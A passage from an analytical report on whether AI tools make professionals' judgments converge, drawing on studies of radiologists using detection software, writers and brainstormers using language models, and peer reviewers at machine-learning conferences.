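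Clinicians' use of software in practice also changes over time, which a study of two sessions cannot show. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the software flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. If one of each read the same flagged scans, they would disagree on about half. Female radiologists were 6 percentage points less likely than male radiologists to overrule the software.

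As a group, however, the radiologists moved towards the software, rejecting 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that it was usually right, or checked it less carefully because the number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled. The software may also have improved. The rejection rate does not show which of these explanations are right. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, though it is a crude measure of reading errors.

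When the software found no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most of these scans really have no clot. To measure how well radiologists catch the software's misses, researchers need to know which scans it got wrong.

### When the software is wrong

In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the software raised agreement between readers from 26% to 72% and their AUC from 0.689 to 0.900. Its output differed from the reference standard in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of those where it raised a false alarm. Two readers who each follow a miss 70% of the time will both follow it at least 40% of the time, and 49% if they decide independently. Some readers would have missed the abnormality anyway, given how poorly they did unaided.

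AI software seldom makes enough errors for researchers to study, so some researchers introduce errors deliberately. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists a suggested score for each mammogram, presented it as an AI's, and made some of the suggestions wrong. The scores used BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right score about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The figures were about 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and about 82% and 46% for very experienced ones.

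Experience therefore made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. A hospital that tested the software only on such cases would conclude that its newest radiologist was as reliable as its most senior one, and would discover the difference only when the software was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when given a wrong suggestion.

These percentages compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show what the radiologists would have decided alone. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans with and without the software's marks. Some marks were false alarms, and on those scans the share of readings in which readers called the artery unremarkable changed as follows.

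| Readers | Without the false mark | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

The three groups gave similar verdicts without the false marks and diverged with them, as the model of advice-taking predicts when people give bad advice different weights. Within the inexperienced group, the marks probably made judgments more alike. If its members judged independently, two of them would have given the same verdict, unremarkable or not, on 54% of the scans without the false mark and 64% with it. The chance that both suspected an aneurysm in a healthy artery would have risen from 13% to 59%, so nearly all of their agreement on the marked scans would have been on the error. Each percentage in the table is based on only 30 readings, and suspecting an aneurysm is not the same as diagnosing one.

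*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents reading breast images, counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This test is stricter than counting all wrong answers, which doesn't show whether readers made the same mistake. It comes close to what a hospital needs to know about two readers, since answers that match the same wrong suggestion also match each other.

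In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some residents who changed a mammogram's score said the software had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their first judgment. When residents changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A resident who becomes surer without seeing anything new is less likely to ask a colleague to look, much like the volunteers who stopped admitting that they did not know the details of a film.

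Telling clinicians to trust themselves more would not solve the problem. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, junior residents were right in 33% of the readings where they and the software disagreed, and consultants in 45%. A resident who always deferred to the software would get more of the disputed mammograms right, but would no longer correct it in the third of them where it was wrong. A consultant who always deferred would gain very little and would lose the chance to correct the software in almost half of the disputed readings.

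### Advice from a language model

Clinicians who consult a language model receive only partly the same advice, as did the volunteers who discussed their decisions with a chatbot. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists diagnosed a set of images alone and then, in a second session, with the help of GPT-4. Their three suggested diagnoses included the right one in 181 of 240 readings (75.4%) without the model and 188 (78.3%) with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The least experienced radiologists improved most.

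The experiment took place in May and June 2023, when a radiologist had to describe the findings to the model in words. Later models can examine the image themselves and are much more capable, so they would probably raise accuracy by more. They might also make the advice more uniform. A model that relies on a radiologist's description misses whatever that radiologist overlooked, but one that reads the scan directly can give every radiologist the same finding, right or wrong.

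Using a language model could make the diagnoses doctors consider more alike without changing their accuracy. Suppose that six doctors each list three possible diagnoses for the same patient. Their lists might include twelve different diseases without the model and only five with it, while the right one appears on four lists both times. The group considers seven fewer diseases with the model, and doctors usually test only for diseases they have thought of. To detect this, a trial has to give several doctors the same case and count the different diagnoses, including the wrong ones.

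### One radiologist instead of two

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram to guard against individual errors. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German system, in which the two radiologists read independently and a conference may settle doubtful cases. Double reading takes a lot of time from radiologists, who are scarce, and most of the images show no sign of cancer.

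The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women either to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial program that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, using the software to support their decisions. Only mammograms scored 10 got a second radiologist. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If that figure counts readings, about 88% of the women in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

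*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women in the trial, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 with double reading, a difference just short of statistical significance. In later results cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, or 29% more cancers with AI support, without a significant rise in false alarms.

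Finding more cancers doesn't prove that fewer harmful ones were missed, because some small cancers would never have caused symptoms and finding them helps nobody. The European panel takes it as a sign of real benefit that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which appear between a normal result and the next screening, because finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms can't lower that number.

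In the latest results, women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading was not worse than double reading by more than a set margin. It supports that conclusion but does not establish that the AI group had fewer missed cancers. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 points higher with AI, a difference the panel describes as significant. But finding more cancers raises sensitivity even if the additional cancers are harmless.

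Most interval cancers are not misses. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing in the other 82, even in hindsight. If the same proportion held in Sweden, preventing a third of the misses would lower the interval rate by only about 10%. A 12% fall could therefore mean a large improvement in reading, though with so few cancers it could also be luck. Likewise, if AI support caused a third more misses, interval cancers would rise by only about 10%, which a trial could easily fail to detect.

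MASAI compared two whole systems, and the one with AI did at least as well as two radiologists. It does not show how often the single reader would notice a cancer that the software had scored low. No second radiologist would see such a cancer, and the first would have the software's low score as reassurance. Every clinic using the same software would have this weakness for the same kinds of tumour, whereas under double reading the cancers missed depend on which two radiologists are on duty.

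The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with the newer version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 2.1 to 93.5%, so in a programme like MASAI's the newer version would send about half as many of these cancers to a single reader. For interval cancers, which the original readers had passed as normal, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. The newer version was therefore better only at finding cancers that radiologists were already finding, though some of the interval cancers were probably not visible to anyone.

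## Do writers who use language models produce more similar texts and opinions?

Radiologists reading a scan usually choose from a few grades, so researchers can count how often two of them agree. Many other decision-makers have to write, such as judges giving reasons for a sentence, social workers reporting on a family, and lawyers drafting an opinion. Two people almost never write the same page, so researchers have to measure how similar the pages are. Most of these researchers have studied stories, essays and brainstorming, which have no right answers, so their results can show whether people's work becomes more alike but not whether people make the same mistakes.

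### How to measure likeness between texts

The usual method turns each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as an arrow and measure the angle between two arrows. The result, *cosine similarity*, is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

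A · B is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers in the two lists. |A| and |B| are the lengths of the arrows. If the lists had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would give 0.

Researchers apply this formula differently. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) compared every pair of essays on the same topic. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) compared each story with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group. The second method gives higher scores, so raw scores from the two studies are not comparable. For example, in a large group whose texts have an average similarity of 0.64 with one another, a typical text has a similarity of about 0.80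 with the group average.

Embeddings mix topic, tone and content, so a higher similarity score does not show which of these has converged. Two reports on the same defendant, one recommending release and the other detention, could have very similar embeddings because they describe the same person and events.

Counting shared words and phrases is easier to interpret, but it misses cases where two people express the same idea in different words. It also counts stock phrases that everyone in a profession uses. Some researchers report the *type-token ratio*, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. For "the dog chased the cat" it is 4/5. This ratio measures variety within one text, so identical copies of an essay with a varied vocabulary would all score high.

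A third method sorts ideas into clusters and counts how many ideas nobody else had. This comes closest to what people usually mean by "the same idea", but the result depends on how broad the clusters are. Two wind-powered toys, for example, may count as one idea or two. The result also depends on the number of people, because each additional idea may overlap with an earlier one. A fair comparison therefore needs groups of equal size.

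### The average effect

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that work by people who used generative AI was more alike than work by people who did not. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a difference of 0.334 standard deviations, which the researchers call small. If the similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen score from the AI users is higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The result held up in the researchers' checks, and publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking findings, did not explain it.

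The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of finding ways to improve public transport, as opposed to listing uses for a paperclip. The transport task has fewer sensible answers, and people probably rely more on the AI's predictable suggestions. De Rooij and Biskjaer found no strong evidence that the effect differed among the other tasks of open-ended listing, writing and visual art.

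Only a few of the studies in the meta-analysis gave people a new creative task after they had stopped using AI, but in those studies people's ideas were still more alike. The experiments on apartments, films and funds could not show whether advice has this kind of lasting influence. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the evidence of a lasting effect preliminary. They say the same of their comparisons of published essays and artworks from before and after the tools became common, which showed a small loss of variety.

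### Eight-sentence stories

Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone. A second could get one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five. Nearly nine in ten of the people offered ideas asked for at least one. They could not paste the ideas into their stories, so they had to write the sentences themselves.

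Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help. The table shows how the two groups with access to AI differed from the writers who worked alone.

| | One idea on offer | Up to five ideas on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, as readers rated it | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (suitable and publishable), as readers rated it | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the rest of the group's stories, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |
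| Similarity to an AI idea, on the same scale | +4.29 | +4.11 |

The stories of people who wrote alone differed by only 8.1 points on the 100-point scale from the least typical to the most typical, so a rise of 0.87 is not negligible. If their scores followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 1.6, and the two increases would be roughly half a standard deviation each, somewhat more than the average in the meta-analysis.

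The quality of the stories became more even too. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most. With up to five AI ideas available, readers rated their stories 10.7% higher for novelty and 11.5% higher for usefulness. The most creative writers gained almost nothing, and readers rated the two groups' stories about equally.

Each reader saw only six stories, so a story could seem novel to all its readers and still resemble dozens they had not read. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because every writer has a reason to take the AI's idea even though the collection becomes less varied when they all do. A member of a large panel who relies heavily on shared advice faces the same dilemma.

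The experiment may overstate how similar the texts become, because everyone who wrote about the sea got ideas from the same one-sentence request to GPT-4, whereas in practice people write their own requests. But it may also understate the similarity, since people outside a laboratory can paste whole paragraphs from the model into their work.

### Nine toys with the same name

In Lee and Chung's brainstorming experiments, people thought of gifts, designed toys from everyday objects or found new uses for household items, some with help from ChatGPT. Each person submitted one idea, and the ideas from ChatGPT users were more original and useful on average. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalyzed the data in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* to measure how much the ideas overlapped.

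One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. *New in Nature*, from the researchers' own Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with others. Nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Penn Today, the university's news site, reports that every idea produced without AI was different. According to the trade publication HR Dive, ChatGPT users produced a narrower set of ideas across all five experiments.

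The 94% figure is so high partly because the researchers counted an idea as overlapping if even one other person had it. If fifty people produced twenty-five ideas and each idea came from two people, the overlap would be 100%, the same as if all fifty had one idea. The toy task is also unusual in that unaided people's ideas did not overlap at all. Professionals judging the same case, such as the radiologists looking for tuberculosis, agree much more even without AI.

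These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's, but Axios' *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* (2025) reports that they were still far less varied than people's. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, though two models are too few to show a trend.

### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

A model's suggestions can also affect some groups of people more than others. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. For about half of the participants, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words whenever they paused for a tenth of a second, and they could press a key to accept.

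The researchers had not told the model to favour any culture, but its most common food suggestions were pizza and sushi, and its most common festival suggestion was Christmas. It suggested Indian examples only after the writer had mentioned something Indian. Agarwal and colleagues found that the suggestions made texts more alike within each country and made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. With the suggestions, Indian writers chose Western foods more often and described their own food and festivals much as a Western outsider would.

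The Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in a typical task, compared with 19% for the Americans. About 53% of the Indians' finished text came from the model, compared with 42% of the Americans'. The Indians also changed accepted suggestions in more of the tasks. Both groups wrote faster with the suggestions, but the Indians gained less speed from each one they accepted. An American who accepts "my favourite food is pizza" may lose very little, because many Americans would have written something similar anyway. In the advice-taking model, the advice was further from the Indians' starting point, so the same weight on it moved them further.

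Before measuring the effect of AI, Agarwal and colleagues compared how similar the essays within each country were when nobody had help. They used 2,728 pairs of essays, but these came from only 53 people, and each essay appears in more than twenty pairs. Counting every pair as a separate observation makes a difference look more certain than it is. Each group had only 24 to 36 people, so the direction of AI's effect is more certain than its size.

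### What newer studies add

All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) studies revision as well as first drafts, comparing how people revised their own argumentative essays with how three language models revised the same drafts. People made smaller changes in meaning, in various directions. The models made larger changes, and all three moved the essays in much the same direction, even though the original drafts differed. The changes were largest when the models were asked to complete or expand an essay.

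A person who writes the first draft alone and then asks a model to improve it can therefore still end up with a text that resembles other people's. But this evidence comes from an embedding, so the common direction could partly be a change in tone.

### Do opinions converge as well as style?

When a text is meant to inform a decision, a shared opinion matters more than a shared tone. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether a writing assistant could change opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that offered to continue their text. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society when it helped one group,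 and that it is bad for society when it helped the other.

Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Compared with writers who had no assistant, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Writers with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who finished in under 160 seconds shifted most towards the assistant's view, so haste explains some of the effect, but those who took four to six minutes also shifted.

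In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Survey answers shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in both groups, and the posts shifted by about 0.5, so some people had apparently written opinions they did not fully share.

The favourable assistant moved many people's opinions in one direction but barely made them more alike. Of those who wrote alone, 35% said yes, 33% said no and the rest were undecided, so two of them chosen at random would give the same answer about 33% of the time. Among those who wrote with the favourable assistant, the figure was at least 35%.

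Whether the assistant narrows the range of opinions also depends on whether everyone uses the same version. The two versions moved written opinions in opposite directions, each by about 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. If half of a population used each version and opinions within each half varied as much as before, the standard deviation across the whole population would rise by about 12%.

Most people did not notice the assistant's slant. Among those whose existing views it supported, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it opposed. Only about 20% of the second group thought it had influenced their argument. Asking people whether the assistant affected their opinion is therefore a poor way to measure its influence.

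Jakesch and colleagues made the assistant as one-sided as they could, to test how much it could change people's opinions. The judges found that 86% of its complete sentences supported the intended side. Ordinary assistants are rarely so partisan, so the experiment is better evidence of what a company or government could do with a popular assistant than of what such assistants do now. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, for example, mostly told users what they already thought.

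Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue more broadly, in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, that language models narrow the range of styles, perspectives and reasoning. A model learns to predict the next word, so it favours whatever is frequent in its training text, which overrepresents the views of English-speaking and wealthy populations. Training on people's ratings of its answers reduces variety further. Users take up the common patterns, and their writing becomes training text for later models.

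As evidence about perspectives, Sourati and colleagues cite researchers who gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values 1,000 times, with its randomness setting raised to produce varied answers. The answers still varied much less than people's and were closest to those of Western, educated and rich societies. But uniform answers from a model don't necessarily make its users think alike, because users may ignore or rewrite them. Sourati and colleagues' evidence on whether people's own opinions change comes largely from the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Their article is an opinion piece, with evidence chosen to support its argument. They acknowledge that there are no long-term studies of how regular use affects people's reasoning, and that some standardisation helps people coordinate.

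Researchers disagree about whether wording or ideas converge more. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which the core content stayed the same while the style became more uniform and less complex. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues suggest that language models make the surface of a text more varied but its ideas more alike, and they tested this on the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants. Both patterns could occur, depending on what people ask the model to do. Polishing a finished text mostly affects its wording, while supplying the idea affects the content, which the writer may then express in their own way, as the storywriters did.

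### Can writers get the variety back?

The similarity may come from writers using the models lazily, in which case better habits would remove it. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that varying the prompt takes little effort, and Meincke suggested starting with human ideas and trying several models. Each suggestion has some evidence for and against it.

Sourati and colleagues cite studies in which model-written texts stayed alike even when researchers raised the randomness setting or asked the model to write as different people. Asking a model to write as an invented person can also produce caricatures. When researchers asked one model for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, its answer began with a remark about being unable to see the border. Wenger and Kenett tested 22 chatbots, and Dolan reports that the chatbots wrote nonsense when the pair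 raised the randomness to get more variety.

Each person's list of ideas can be varied even when everyone's lists are alike. If ten people use the same prompt and each get twenty very different ideas, but they are the same twenty, the group has no more ideas than one of its members. Better prompts help the group only if they lead its members to different ideas, and people who learn their prompts from the same guide may still get similar ones.

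*Editing.* The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study wrote every sentence of their stories themselves, but the stories still became more alike because the similarity was in the ideas. The Indian writers edited suggestions in almost two-thirds of their tasks, and their texts still became more like American ones. In the social media experiment, slower writers shifted about half as much as the fastest, so taking more time reduced the influence but did not remove it.

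*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that people who used a language model only to look things up wrote essays as varied as those of people without one. These writers may have had more to say in the first place, so it isn't certain that others would write equally varied essays if told to use a model this way.

Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that a model harms creativity most when people use it while they are still looking for ideas, which supports Meincke's advice to start with human ideas. But a model that revises finished drafts can still make them more alike. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely varied the stage at which a person contributes, so nobody can yet say with confidence which stage matters most.

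Having writers use different models may not make their texts much more varied, because the models resemble one another. Wenger and Kenett found that different chatbots gave more similar answers than 102 people did. Another option is to give each writer two assistants with different roles. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that this could expose writers to a wider range of possibilities, but it could also distract them.

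Individual writers have little reason to use any of these remedies because of the social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser describe. An organisation that wants varied work would have to ask for it.

### When the text carries a judgment

Applying these findings to court reports, expert opinions and professional assessments is an inference, because the people in the experiments were writing stories, essays and short posts, and hardly any of them had professional expertise in the task. Assessors also work from a file whose facts limit what they can reasonably write. This leaves less variety for an AI assistant to remove, and gives assessors grounds for rejecting suggestions that do not fit the file.

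However, some features of assessment make convergence more likely. An assessor who has to work out why a child misses school, or what a prisoner needs before release, is solving a defined problem with a limited number of plausible answers. The meta-analysis found the strongest effect on similar tasks. If assessors ask the same assistant for possible explanations, they may consider the same few and overlook the same others, even if each assessor weighs them carefully.

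A supervisor could not reliably tell from the texts whether assessors had reached their conclusions independently. Assessors who reach their conclusions separately may hand in similar reports if they polish them with the same model, while those who take the same explanation from a model may hand in reports that look independent if they write it up themselves. Asking the assessors might not help either, since most people in the social media experiment did not notice the assistant's influence.

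Uniform wording may also remove clues that supervisors use. Sourati and colleagues describe how polishing text with a language model weakens the link between people's writing and their personality, age or politics, and they worry that it could hide early signs of Alzheimer's disease. It could similarly hide an assessor's doubt, because a model asked to make a report clearer may remove a hesitant sentence or odd detail that might have prompted a supervisor to reopen the file.

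To test these inferences, researchers would have to give several professionals the same file, let some of them use an assistant, and record their conclusions, reasons and any mistakes separately from the wording. Peer review of scientific papers comes close to this design, because several reviewers judge the same paper and each gives a score as well as written comments.

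## Do peer reviewers who use language models still give separate opinions?

At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, three or more people usually review each paper separately, describing its strengths and weaknesses and scoring it from 1 to 10. The authors reply, an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper, and more senior organisers decide. ICLR publishes all its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so researchers can compare different people's reviews of the same paper, in years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Reviewers write in the autumn before each conference, so the reviews for ICLR 2027 date from late 2026.

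A shared tool had plenty of disagreement to remove, as the NeurIPS experiments with two committees showed.

### How many reviews involve a language model

It is hard to tell whether a single review came from a language model, so Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated the share of such text across a whole conference. They had a model review past papers using the conference's own instructions, then compared how often each adjective appeared in those reviews and in human reviews written before ChatGPT. Suppose an adjective appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 21 of every 1,000 machine-written ones. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences at a new conference, about 10% of the sentences probably came from a model, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3. Liang and colleagues used all the adjectives together and found the share that best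 fit their combined frequencies. On test mixtures of known composition, the estimate was off by less than 2.4 percentage points.

"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that a language model had written or substantially modified 10.6% of review sentences at ICLR 2024, and between 6.5% and 16.9% at the four conferences it covered. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and in those from reviewers who reported low confidence. That fits the laboratory finding that people take more advice when a task is hard. Correcting grammar with ChatGPT barely changed the estimate, but expanding a reviewer's notes into full paragraphs raised it, so a high share doesn't prove that the model supplied the opinions.

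Newer figures are higher but vary. News Ghana's *Artificial Intelligence Reshapes Scientific Peer Review as Adoption Surges* reports a 2025 survey of 1,645 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, in which 53% of reviewers used AI tools, though only about 19% used them to assess methods, statistics or experimental design. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that more than 30% of reviews at the journal *Organization Science* involve some AI. The detection company Pangram classed 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*).

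Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, ran two other detectors on the ICLR 2027 reviews. One flagged 62.7% of them and the other 16.8%. Part of the difference comes from how they treat human reviews that a model had only polished. The first flagged about 40% of these and the second about 8%.

Banning the tools reduces their use but does not end it. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, forbade some of its 2026 reviewers to use language models and let others use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed the reviewers anonymously afterwards for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. About half had used a model, including 22.5% of those under the ban. Among those with permission, 36.5% admitted to at least one use the rules still prohibited, such as asking the model for a paper's weaknesses.

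### Similar wording and the same criticisms

Liang and colleagues also looked for signs that reviews were becoming alike. They averaged the embeddings of each paper's reviews, then compared the review closest to the average with the one farthest from it. The closest reviews contained more AI-modified text than the farthest. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared reviews of different papers at ICLR 2026 and found that AI-generated reviews were slightly more alike than the rest, with a mean similarity of 0.486 against 0.467. They also had AI agents review 60 of the papers, and the agents' reviews of the same paper had a similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the human reviews. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of more than a fifth of the papers.

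Embeddings also reflect tone and stock phrases, so none of this establishes that two reviewers raised the same objection. Gusev tested that directly by having a language model list the separate criticisms in each review, then group those that described the same problem in the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one reviewer raises eight problems, another raises five and they share one, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%.

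| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between two reviews of a paper | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Overlap when the detector flagged both reviews | 14.1% | 27.5% |
| Overlap when it flagged neither | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Pairs in which it flagged both | 21.3% | 40.4% |
| Different problems raised by three reviewers together | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| Problems that a third reviewer adds to the other two | 6.12 | 5.46 |

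Overlap had stayed between about 9% and 11% from 2020 to 2025. It also rose at ICML and NeurIPS in their latest rounds, though by less.

Changes in wording explain little of the increase in overlap. When Gusev had a model polish old human reviews or rewrite them from an outline of their points, overlap rose by less than one point. Between 2026 and 2027, the overlap in criticisms nearly doubled, but whole-review similarity, the kind of measure that Liang and Baumann used, hardly changed, so embeddings would not have detected the increase.

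It is harder to say how much of it AI caused. Some papers have weaknesses that everyone notices, so the gap between the second and third rows of the table could partly reflect which papers the flagged reviewers had. Gusev therefore compared flagged and unflagged pairs of reviews within the same paper, and the flagged pairs overlapped by 4.5 points more. When he applied the same detector to reviews from before ChatGPT, treating the highest-scoring 45% as flagged, this difference was absent or negative. So the detector doesn't simply pick out reviewers who make conventional criticisms.

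Overlap also rose by 3.7 points between reviews that the detector did not flag. Gusev speculates that reviewers may have taken criticisms from a model and written them up themselves, as the storywriters did with GPT-4's ideas. No text detector could catch that. ICLR also changed its review form in 2027 to ask for "critical weaknesses" instead of "weaknesses", which may have steered reviewers towards the same main problems. The number of papers with at least three reviews doubled, so the mix of reviewers probably changed too.

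A weakness of the measurement is that language models did the matching and no person checked it. Repeating the whole procedure on a sample with each of three other models also showed a rise of 7 to 10 points.

The practical loss so far is modest, since about 85% of a third reviewer's criticisms were new in 2026 and about 75% in 2027. Not all of the added overlap is bad, because if two reviewers both spot an error in a proof, the area chair has better grounds for rejecting the paper. The rise in overlap is evidence that reviewers agree more, but Gusev did not judge whether the shared criticisms were correct.

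Whether reviewers still give separate opinions depends largely on how many reviewers of the same paper use a model. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature*-family journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people. An AI reviewer and a person overlapped far less than two AI reviewers did, so replacing one person with one AI barely reduced the panel's variety. The AI reviews were entirely machine-written, so they probably exaggerate the overlap between people who edit a model's suggestions. In either case, the number of pairs in which both reviewers use a model grows much faster than the number of users. The detector flagged both reviews in 0.4% of ICLR pairs in 2024 and in 40.4% in 2027.

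### Scores

There is no comparable evidence that reviewers' verdicts have become more alike. Most researchers have asked instead whether AI-assisted reviewers give higher scores.

Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, used a detector to identify AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024, which made up at least 15.8% of the total. AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average than unassisted reviews of the same paper. When an AI-assisted reviewer and an unassisted one gave a paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time. Among borderline papers matched on topic and on all scores but one, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted.

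*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) adds that AI-assisted reviews were more generous by 0.25 points to papers written without AI and by 0.63 points to papers written with it.

If using AI makes one of a paper's three reviewers slightly more generous, their scores move a little further apart, but if it affects all three, the scores rise together. That is a shared error unless unaided reviewers were too harsh. But reviewers who use AI might be more generous even without it, perhaps because they are in a hurry and a rejection takes longer to justify.

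ICML ran a randomised trial in 2026, which avoids that objection. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 10% to the ban. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average score was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 without it. The acceptance rates were 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% without it. On 940 papers that had randomly assigned reviewers of both kinds, the two groups' scores differed by 0.002.

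This does not refute the ICLR finding, because the two groups of reviewers differed too little in their use of language models. Pangram classed 48% of the reviews by people under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% of the other reviews. If an AI-assisted review raises a score by 0.14, changing 13 reviews in every 100 would raise the average by about 0.02, which is within the trial's margin of error of 0.07. The trial is good evidence that a conference's policy barely affects its scores, but weaker evidence about the effects of the tools themselves.

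Kim and colleagues compared averages, which can't show whether reviewers of the same paper agreed more. The spread of papers' average scores is weak evidence that they didn't. If reviewers of the same paper had agreed more while individual scores varied as much as before, the papers' averages would have spread further apart, because fewer disagreements would have cancelled out. The standard deviation of those averages was instead slightly lower without the ban, at 0.72 compared with 0.74 under it.

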